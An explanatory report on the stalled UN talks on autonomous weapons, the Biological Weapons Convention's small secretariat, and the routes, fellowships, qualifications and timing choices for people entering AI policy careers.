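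The talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members agreed in 2013 to discuss the subject, and experts met informally each year from 2014 to 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2016 the members set up a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), which has met every year since.

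About 100 governments want binding rules, and many of them argue that the existing laws of war were not written with machines that choose targets in mind. The United States prefers voluntary norms, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Russia says existing law is enough. Its delegate told a preparatory meeting in September that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

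Because everyone has to agree, the talks have moved forward a few words at a time. In December 2021 the members told the expert group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", as GGE on LAWS (2022) records. Two years later they asked it for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". A briefing from the Dutch mission in Geneva, the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, calls this "a carefully crafted formula". (An instrument can be anything from a binding treaty to a declaration.)

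The members spent the week of November 16, 2026 arguing over the next formula. At first, most supported talks on a binding protocol, to finish by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes their concessions. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, November 21, the draft called for them to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia still objected. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed, although the convention's full title contains almost the same phrase.

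Løvold campaigns for a treaty, so his account comes from one side. But Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided over the conference, also said that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

The expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and governments will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. The group must now produce a whole instrument rather than possible measures, which is progress from the 2021 formula. One diplomat said of a protocol that "at least it remains a possibility", according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). Any single government can still block the instrument at the end.

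### How the "two-tier" approach entered the text

The expert group's work rests on what governments usually call the two-tier approach, which is to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. France and Germany's *Outline for a normative and operational framework on emerging technologies* (2021) set out an early version. That year the group's chair also took up a French and German distinction between fully and partially autonomous weapons, according to the Stockholm research institute SIPRI. The *Working paper* (2022) by Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden gave the approach its name in August 2022.

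It spread quickly. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 6*, a campaign group's record of the 2022 session, found that the vast majority of participating governments supported it. Even the United States, which defended non-binding agreements, thought it was the most promising way forward.

In 2024 Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who then chaired the group, combined governments' proposals into a single draft and kept revising it. The table compares the proposals with the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) and with the group's final report, which Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes.

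| Stage | Weapons to rule out | Conditions for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| French and German outline, September 2021 | Lethal weapons that operate completely outside a human chain of command | Legal reviews, human control, limits on time and area |
| Seven-country paper, August 2022 | The same | Much the same |
| Rolling text, December 2025 | Weapons that cannot comply with the law of war, or whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as that law requires | Human judgement and control, limits on targets, time and area, and a way to deactivate the weapon |
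| Final report, September 2026 | Restrictions on weapons that cannot comply with the law of war | Human control and judgement, but no reference to predictability or reliability |

The ban became easier to accept partly because it now requires less of states. France and Germany had described a kind of machine to ban, but the rolling text mostly describes weapons that nobody could use lawfully anyway, which the seven countries had already called "de facto prohibited". Most of the new material is in the conditions. The conditions in the 2025 draft most relevant to people who worry about losing control of AI are that a weapon should not significantly change its own mission without human intervention, and that people should be able to deactivate it in time. The draft says only that states "should" ensure these things.

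American and Russian diplomats cut more from the text in September 2026. They spent nearly 15 hours revising it on the last day of the expert group's session and removed a requirement for people to review AI-chosen targets before an attack, according to Prokerala's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which relays a Washington Post investigation. In den Bosch still called the result "monumental". Austria's delegate thought it fell well short of expectations and complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute.

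The two-tier idea itself survived, and Thöni said in November that the next stage should be to work out which weapons the law of war forbids and which ones governments can regulate.

### Who does the work

**Legal advisers** from foreign and defence ministries check what each phrase would commit their country to, and whether a definition covers weapons its army already has. The United States and Russia each sent about ten legal experts in September, nearly double the number in many other delegations. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a Xinhua report on the same investigation, adds that the changes came too fast for smaller delegations. One more competent lawyer might therefore make a noticeable difference to a small country.

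Diplomats look for allies and decide what to concede, within instructions from home. In November, Russia's head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no authority to agree to "negotiations" of any kind. Negotiating skill is of little use against such an instruction. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a treaty as a bloc, so diplomats from smaller countries can take prominent roles. When talks ran past their deadline, Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, urged compromise because "we cannot leave the table with empty hands", according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026).

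**UN staff** at the Office for Disarmament Affairs and the convention's small support unit organise sessions, circulate documents and help the chair, but have no vote. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) does more analytical work. For example, its *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023) collects governments' ideas.

**Lawyers at the International Committee of the Red Cross** (ICRC), which has a special role in developing the law of war, propose treaty language. Just before the September session, ICRC (2026) recommended a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly. Such a ban would go well beyond the rolling text.

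Campaigners brief delegates, speak at open sessions and track governments' positions. The coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 76 governments in favour of negotiations in September and 98 in November. The second figure includes governments that were only "open to" a binding instrument, so support may have grown by less than 22. In den Bosch held an online consultation in January for observers, including campaign groups, according to Acheson (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. But in September officials asked the campaigners to leave before the most important edits.

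### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans its nearly 190 member countries from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons. The equivalent treaty on chemical weapons has an organisation of about 500 people that inspects factories and stockpiles, but nobody inspects laboratories under the biological convention. The Soviet Union ran an enormous secret biological weapons programme for years after joining.

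Governments spent the second half of the 1990s drafting a protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of companies and defence laboratories. The argument has some force, because the same equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon, and a small laboratory is easy to hide. In 2022 the convention's members set up a working group that could discuss verification again. Three years later they still disagreed about whether they needed a binding verification system.

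President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention using an AI verification system. He did not explain how the system would work.

The Biological Weapons Convention's support unit in Geneva began with three staff. The 2022 review conference added a fourth post and extended the unit's mandate to 2027. Around 2020, the convention's annual budget was about $1.4 million, roughly a seventh of the American AI testing institute's current funding.

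A legal officer there can help a government write a law that makes biological weapons a crime, or complete its yearly declaration about its laboratories and disease outbreaks, which only about half the members usually submit. A scientific officer can explain to delegates what new protein design methods make possible, and could help them judge whether an AI verification system would detect anything. Neither officer can enter a laboratory or accuse a country of cheating.

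Some of the most practical work on engineered pathogens is therefore national. Companies that sell made-to-order DNA can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous pathogens and check who is buying. In 2024 the White House issued a framework that would require federally funded researchers to buy from companies that screen, but it did not bind private buyers. In May 2025 Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. Britain published voluntary guidance in 2024, and in December 2025 the European Commission proposed compulsory screening.

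A lawyer who drafts one of these national rules has a much clearer way to change what a laboratory can buy than a treaty official does. But a buyer who fails one country's checks may try a supplier in another, so the rules work better if other countries adopt them too.

### How much one person can change

The best argument for working at a small secretariat is that each person makes up a large share of the staff. At the biological weapons unit, one officer is a quarter of the staff, and delegates from countries without their own specialists may rely on that officer to explain the science. In den Bosch's team had similar influence over the autonomous weapons talks, because every government spent more than two years discussing a draft that the team maintained.

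The opposing argument is that great powers decide the outcome regardless. In November, the treaty's supporters had far more votes and still could not keep the word "negotiate". National policy may also matter more than the Geneva text. A 2023 Pentagon directive contains safeguards similar to some that the Americans helped delete. In June, Trump ordered officials to update the directive within 90 days, as 谭 also reports. A Pentagon lawyer working on that update might affect more weapons than anyone at the UN.

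The evidence from 2026 favours the sceptics on whether a rule becomes binding. Small teams have more influence over a rule's content, although the September cuts show that this influence is also limited. A job on the Pentagon directive is probably the better choice for an American with a realistic chance of getting one. An Austrian or New Zealander doesn't have that option and may achieve more at a foreign ministry.

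Smaller countries could also leave the consensus process. Governments negotiated the treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions outside it, with a lot of help from campaigners. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither. A treaty on autonomous weapons without them might still pressure their allies and arms companies, but it would not bind the countries most able to build the weapons. Løvold thinks governments that are serious about the problem must now try to negotiate outside the consensus process, though others may prefer to wait for 2028.

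### Ways in

| Route | Who can usually apply | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomatic service | Citizens of the country | Diplomats rotate, and may get only a few years on weapons |
| Foreign-ministry legal adviser | Citizens with a legal qualification | Few posts, and the government sets the position |
| UN Junior Professional Officer | Mostly citizens of the government paying for the post, often up to about age 32 | Fixed term, with no promise of a later job |
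| UN Young Professionals Programme | People up to 32 from countries with too few UN staff | A competitive exam, then often a long wait |
| Secondment | People already working for a government or another suitable employer | Closed to most newcomers |
| Campaign group or research institute | Depends mainly on the right to work in the country | No vote, and no seat at closed meetings |

The nationality rules make a general ranking of these routes fairly useless. A German may be able to apply for a junior post that the German government pays for, while an equally good candidate from a country that funds no such posts needs another route. The UN also began cutting posts in 2025 because it was short of money.

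Working for a nongovernmental organisation is often the quickest way to attend the talks. SIPRI sent three researchers to the expert group's September 2025 session, according to its *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts*. Someone who attends for a few years will know the text and the delegates, which is useful preparation for a ministry job. The work takes patience. The CCW's 2025 annual meeting, for example, skipped its general debate and lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

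International jobs on AI issues other than weapons are newer and still scarce. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess AI's risks and benefits, along with a yearly dialogue between governments. The experts serve in a personal capacity. Staff at the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies support them and help prepare the panel's reports, work that suits people who can summarise technical research for diplomats. National governments also need negotiators, including at Britain's AI Security Institute.

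## How people find and enter these jobs

Some of these jobs are advertised publicly and others are filled through personal connections, so candidates have to look for both. New York's AI oversight office advertised its policy job, while Ben Buchanan got his White House job because a former boss hired him. Many people start by applying for a short research fellowship, but most of them don't get one.

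### Where to look for vacancies

Specialist job boards are the easiest place to start. In 2026 the *Opportunities Board* listed a training programme in Brussels, policy jobs at nonprofits and jobs at two California state agencies. 80,000 Hours runs a similar board, which includes AI policy jobs in the US government.

Listings on the Opportunities Board are short and can leave out important details. For example, the board listed $18,000 as the pay for a fellowship at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. But according to IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*, senior fellows get $24,000, and anyone based in Washington or London gets another $3,000. AI writes some of the board's descriptions, so it is worth reading the employer's own advert before applying.

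Job board editors also have to recognise that a job is relevant. An advert for a licensing officer at the Bureau of Industry and Security, or for a charity lawyer in an attorney general's office, might not mention AI, even though people in these roles helped decide who could buy Nvidia's chips and who controls OpenAI.

USAJOBS lists most vacancies in the US federal civil service. Britain has a similar site, Civil Service Jobs, and most American states have their own. Searching these sites only for "artificial intelligence" will miss many relevant jobs, so it helps to also try terms such as "export licensing" or "consumer protection". The House and Senate also publish lists of vacancies, but members' offices don't have to use them. Political appointees often get their jobs through people they know.

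### Conversations and referrals

Career guides emphasize meeting people. 80,000 Hours says it isn't unusual to have 20 to 30 informal conversations when trying to enter a new part of Washington's policy world. In a May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, its co-founder Benjamin Todd suggested using such conversations to ask what to do over the next three months to have the best chance of getting a particular job. He also recommends producing a piece of real work to show employers, such as a blog post on a policy question.

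Some organisations have made referrals more formal. Pivotal Research, which runs a fellowship in London, pays $1,000 to anyone who recommends a successful applicant. GovAI recently advertised for a manager whose projects might include expanding its "referral pipeline". Horizon's career accelerator invites its best rejected applicants to a workshop in Washington and puts them on lists of promising candidates, according to *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, an online post comparing organisations' rejection letters.

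Referrals save time for employers with thousands of applications to read, but they favour people who already know somebody. Some evidence of this comes from MATS, a fellowship mainly for technical research on AI safety. When it analysed how it chooses fellows, MATS (2026) found that a reference from an AI safety organisation helped applicants more than any other kind of reference. Fellows with such a reference later got only modestly better ratings from their mentors, and their other strengths explained most of the difference. The reference may therefore have helped people get in while adding little information to the rest of their application.

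IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* names 28 fellows from varied backgrounds, including a Marine Corps pilot, a law student at Howard University and an undergraduate at the New Jersey Institute of Technology. But nine list a degree or current course at Harvard, Oxford, Princeton or Yale, and at least five had already taken part in another programme in the field. IAPS doesn't say who applied, so it is hard to tell whether this mix comes from its selection or its pool of applicants.

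People who cannot afford to spend weeks meeting strangers in Washington are at a disadvantage, however talented they are. Networks can also narrow the range of opinion, because people tend to recommend others who think as they do. Coefficient Giving funds both GovAI and Horizon, which makes it harder for a newcomer who disagrees with the funder's priorities to find another route into the field.

### The main research fellowships

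A research fellow spends a few months on a project with a mentor and meets people who may later hire them. Horizon's fellowship instead places people in government offices, and LawAI's fellowships are mainly for lawyers. The terms for GovAI's Washington programme come from *DC Winter Fellowship 2027*, and the programme's results come from GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

| | GovAI, Washington | IAPS | Pivotal |
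|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 12 weeks | 12 weeks | 9 weeks |
| Pay | $21,000, plus help with travel | $18,000 or $24,000, plus $3,000 in Washington or London | £6,000 or £8,000 in a recent round |
| Place | Washington | Washington, London or remote, after two weeks in Washington | London |
| Who can apply | People with the right to work in the US. No particular degree | People of any background, but IAPS cannot provide American or British work visas | People who want a research or policy career in AI safety |
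| Odds | Roughly 1 in 220 for all GovAI's fellowships in 2025 | No rate published. Up to 45 places | About 3% |
| Later jobs, by its own account | About 60% of alumni in a longer-term AI governance job after a year | Names employers such as RAND, but gives no percentage | Names employers such as GovAI and Britain's AI Security Institute, but gives no percentage |

GovAI and IAPS each pay an ordinary fellow in Washington $21,000. Fellowships can last longer than advertised. More than half of the last IAPS group extended theirs by 4 to 12 weeks, and Pivotal funds some projects for up to six more months.

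GovAI received 18,000 applications in 2025 and hosted 81 fellows (the figure is 74 in its director's introduction to the same report). These numbers are only a rough guide to an applicant's odds, because some people probably applied more than once and some of the applications may have been for places in 2026.

In summer 2026, 445 people applied to MATS's policy and strategy track and 17 of them got an offer, according to MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*. That is just under 4%, though applicants could choose several tracks. Of the 201 who reached the final stage, about 8% got an offer.

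A rejection is weaker evidence of a person's ability than it may seem. In three earlier MATS groups, the information in applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in fellows' later ratings. A coding test predicted who got in but not how well they did. The ratings cover only people MATS accepted, who were probably more alike than applicants as a whole, so applications may be better for screening out very weak candidates than for choosing between good ones.

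The rejection letters are often little help. Nearly all suggest applying again, and almost half recommend courses from BlueDot Impact, which many applicants have already taken. Reapplying makes sense for someone who narrowly missed a place, but someone better suited to operations or communications could waste years applying for research fellowships. GovAI and IAPS now have "applied" tracks for such people. GovAI says the jobs most in demand include operations, communications, programme management and policy engagement.

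By early December 2026, applications had closed for the GovAI and IAPS fellowships starting in the first half of 2027, including GovAI's summer fellowships. Someone who decided this winter to change careers would have to wait for a later round or find another route.

### What a placement rate can show

GovAI's 60% is an encouraging result, but, as with Horizon's figure for its alumni, some of these people would have found such jobs anyway.

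Suppose that 60 out of 100 fellows work in AI governance a year after their fellowship. If 45 of the 100 would have done so without it, the programme created 15 careers. If only 10 would have, it created 50. The placement rate is 60% in both cases, so it cannot distinguish a very useful programme from one that mostly selects people who would have entered the field anyway.

Testing whether fellowships work would require comparing fellows with similar people who didn't take part. *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, an online audit of 17 programmes, found that none had published such a comparison, followed up rejected applicants or assigned places at random. Programmes that discussed what would have happened without them relied on asking participants. The audit estimates that at least $70 million has gone into programmes of this kind.

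Programs could make a fairly good comparison without much difficulty by tracking applicants who narrowly missed a place. In summer 2026, MATS made 126 offers and put another 63 people on a waiting list. The people on the list who never got a place must have been close to the standard, and MATS could ask them in two years what they are doing. GovAI already has a database of its alumni's careers and could add applicants who reached its final round.

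The programmes may still work despite the missing evidence. A fellowship that gets someone into a job a year sooner could be valuable even if they would have got there eventually, particularly if important decisions about AI will be made soon. Fellowships also save employers some work by screening candidates. But an applicant giving up a good salary can't tell from a list of impressive alumni how much the programme helped them, because it may have selected people who would have succeeded anyway.

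### What qualifications buy

80,000 Hours says employers often require or strongly prefer an advanced degree for senior jobs in Washington, and such a degree can help a person enter the civil service at a higher level. It also thinks experience in technical research or industry is often more useful than a generic policy background.

| Qualification | Usual time in the US | What it mainly opens |
|---|---|---|
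| Law degree | Three years after a bachelor's degree | Drafting, enforcement, litigation and company counsel jobs, which nearly always require one |
| Policy master's | One or two years | Policy jobs in Washington, sometimes at a higher grade |
| Doctorate | Often five years or more | Academic jobs, specialist jobs in testing and some science fellowships |
| Technical background | Varies | Model testing, and advising officials who have no specialist of their own |

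The law degree is usually the most expensive. Tuition at leading private schools is around $80,000 a year, so three years can come to more than $300,000 with living costs. Scholarships reduce this for many students, and public universities often charge state residents much less. Since July 2026, new law students have been able to borrow no more than $50,000 a year and $200,000 in total from the federal government. After ten years of payments, the government forgives the rest of these loans for people who work for a public body or an eligible nonprofit, but it does not forgive private loans.

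Training as a lawyer costs less in England, where law is an undergraduate subject and British students pay just under £10,000 a year in fees. Graduates in other subjects can qualify as solicitors by passing exams and completing two years of legal work.

The best reason to get a law degree is to do a job that legally requires one. The degree can also substitute for years of experience, as in the advert for New York's policy job. 80,000 Hours lists both law degrees and policy master's degrees as useful for government, but a law degree takes three years and a policy master's takes one or two, so law school is hard to justify for someone who wants to be a legislative aide or think-tank researcher. Todd thinks people with long careers behind them should concentrate on what they can do in the next few years, which is another reason for them not to go to law school.

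People who only need a grounding in AI policy can take much cheaper courses. BlueDot's governance course takes six full days, or longer part-time. GovAI's part-time American course is free and takes five hours a week for 12 weeks, but it accepts only policy professionals in government and think tanks.

### Citizenship and security clearances

Most US federal jobs require citizenship. Green card holders can apply for some jobs in Congress, but 80,000 Hours warns that these are even harder for them to get. Many think tanks accept foreigners, though they still need permission to work in the country. IAPS can employ remote fellows in many countries, which makes it one of the more realistic American programmes for someone abroad. EU citizens can also apply for contract jobs at the AI Office.

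Some jobs in defence, intelligence and national security also require a security clearance. Applicants cannot get one in advance because an employer has to sponsor it. Investigators then check the person's background, which can take many months. Current illegal drug use generally rules a person out, including marijuana use, which remains illegal under federal law even in states that allow it. Past use can also cause difficulties, so it helps students who might want such a job to know the rules well before applying.

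### Prepare for years, or act now?

Todd's interview sets out three scenarios for AI. In the first, AI can do AI research by itself within a couple of years, as staff at the leading companies expect. That would speed up further progress and could produce artificial general intelligence by about 2028 to 2030. In the second, shortages of computing power and other obstacles delay automated AI research until the early 2030s. In the third, current methods stop improving soon and progress levels off, perhaps for decades.

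Nobody knows when AI research will be automated. Todd cites Jack Clark of Anthropic, who has put the chance of this happening by the end of 2028 at 60%. Clark sees the technology up close, but people at AI companies may be too confident in it.

The argument for acting now is that in the first scenario, governments would be least prepared and few people would be working on the problem, so each capable person would make more of a difference. If that scenario did not happen, most of them could go back to building a longer career.

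But a new graduate may be able to do very little by 2029. Todd estimates that someone who has spent ten years working their way up in government might be 10 or even 100 times better placed to help. General experience can also prove useful in unplanned ways. Jess Whittlestone studied philosophy and then worked on evidence-based policy at Britain's Behavioural Insights Team. She later moved into AI and eventually led AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Her career is only one example, and people whose general experience didn't prove useful are rarely interviewed about their careers.

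Todd combines the two arguments by comparing a person's growing ability to help with the shrinking value of each person's help as more people take AI seriously. He puts the best moment to act where the two curves cross. Strictly, it comes when another year of preparation no longer adds enough to make up for the delay. One can test this by multiplying two numbers:

*growth in ability over a year × share of leverage left after a year*

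Waiting a year is worthwhile if the factor by which a person's ability grows, multiplied by the fraction of leverage left after that year, is above 1. Todd's estimates for a beginner are a tenfold or hundredfold gain over ten years, which is about 26% or 58% a year. If leverage falls by 20% a year (an invented figure), the results are 1.26 × 0.8 = 1.01 and 1.58 × 0.8 = 1.26, so waiting is almost exactly neutral on the lower estimate and clearly worthwhile on the higher one. For someone whose ability grows by only 3% a year, the result is 0.82, so every year of waiting is a loss.

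The calculation leaves out the chance that a decisive moment comes early and preparation turns out useless. It also treats preparation and useful work as separate, although a junior lawyer on an AI case is doing both. Todd concludes that younger people should generally plan for a scenario a little slower than the shortest one, while established people can concentrate on the shortest.

An American law student now in the second year will graduate in spring 2028, take the bar exam that summer and probably start practising late in the year. In Todd's first scenario, that may be too late to influence much, but leaving now would mean giving up the licence after paying for half the degree. In the second scenario, the student would have several years' experience as a lawyer when the important decisions were made.

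Finishing the degree is therefore probably right. In the meantime, LawAI's summer fellowships are open for applications until January 29, and an attorney general's office may take summer interns. A paper on how the new state laws define an incident would already be useful to officials, and would give the student something to show employers. The choice after graduation is harder. A clerkship followed by several years at a law firm is good preparation if AI develops slowly, but someone who expects faster development would do better to go straight into enforcement or legislative work on AI.

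A regulator who has spent 15 years inspecting banks or medical devices already knows how companies hide problems and how to write a rule that survives a challenge. Few AI specialists know either. A three-year law degree would add little to this, and a regulator earning $150,000 a year would lose $450,000 in salary on top of the cost of tuition.

They still need to learn about AI, and they can start with a part-time course while keeping their job. They could then apply to a state AI office or a legislative committee, or ask to lead AI work at their own agency. Staying at their agency is easy to overlook as an option, and it would let them keep their authority and contacts. A senior fellowship at IAPS would introduce them to more people in the field, but it pays $24,000 for three months, about $13,500 less than they would earn in that time, and they might have no job to return to. The fellowship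 makes most sense if their agency will give them leave.

Todd says people have moved into AI work within months, and that moving into policy this quickly is "very possible", but he also says that many of the jobs are very competitive. Because the odds of getting a fellowship are a few per cent or less, neither person should resign before they have an offer. If they don't get one, Todd suggests spending a year or two learning a useful skill in any field that teaches it.

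### What AI is doing to junior jobs

Junior lawyers and policy staff have traditionally learned by doing research, summarising documents and writing first drafts. AI can now do much of this work. GovAI reports a randomised trial that tested two kinds of AI on legal work, one that looks up documents before it answers and one that reasons through a problem in steps. Productivity rose by 34% to 140% on most tasks, so ten hours of work would take about four to seven and a half hours.

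Todd points out that partly automating a job often increases employment, because the work gets cheaper and people want more of it, so employers won't necessarily hire fewer juniors. For example, AI is good at reading scans, but American radiologists are still in demand and very well paid because reading scans takes up only about a third of their time. He is less confident about accountants, because most people need their accounts done only once a year, however cheap it becomes.

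Legal and policy work probably includes both kinds. A company needs only one contract for a deal, so its law firm might manage with fewer junior associates. The Bureau of Industry and Security has had a large backlog of licence applications, which faster staff could clear. A legislator's office that has never had time to read companies' safety frameworks could start reading them.

Juniors are still more exposed than their bosses, because research and drafting take up more of their day. Todd expects many organisations to become more top-heavy in the short term, with fewer junior workers and more managers overseeing AI agents. This is a forecast rather than a measurement, and the trial measured speed rather than hiring. But AI is already doing some junior work in this field. MATS used a language model to screen its 2,203 applications for summer 2026 and to score those that passed, a task that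 might otherwise have gone to junior staff. (It also found that applicants whose writing looked AI-generated tended to do worse.)

Somebody has to check what AI produces, and people usually learn to spot bad legal arguments by making mistakes in their own. An employer that stops hiring juniors saves money now but may have nobody to promote in ten years. That hardly matters in the shortest of Todd's scenarios, but in the slowest it could leave agencies without experienced staff.

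A beginner choosing between two jobs should ask what juniors there do besides research and drafting. Negotiating with another office, questioning a company and briefing a sceptical legislator are harder to automate, and they make up much of senior people's work in this field. Small offices may give juniors more of this work than large firms do, because they have fewer senior staff.
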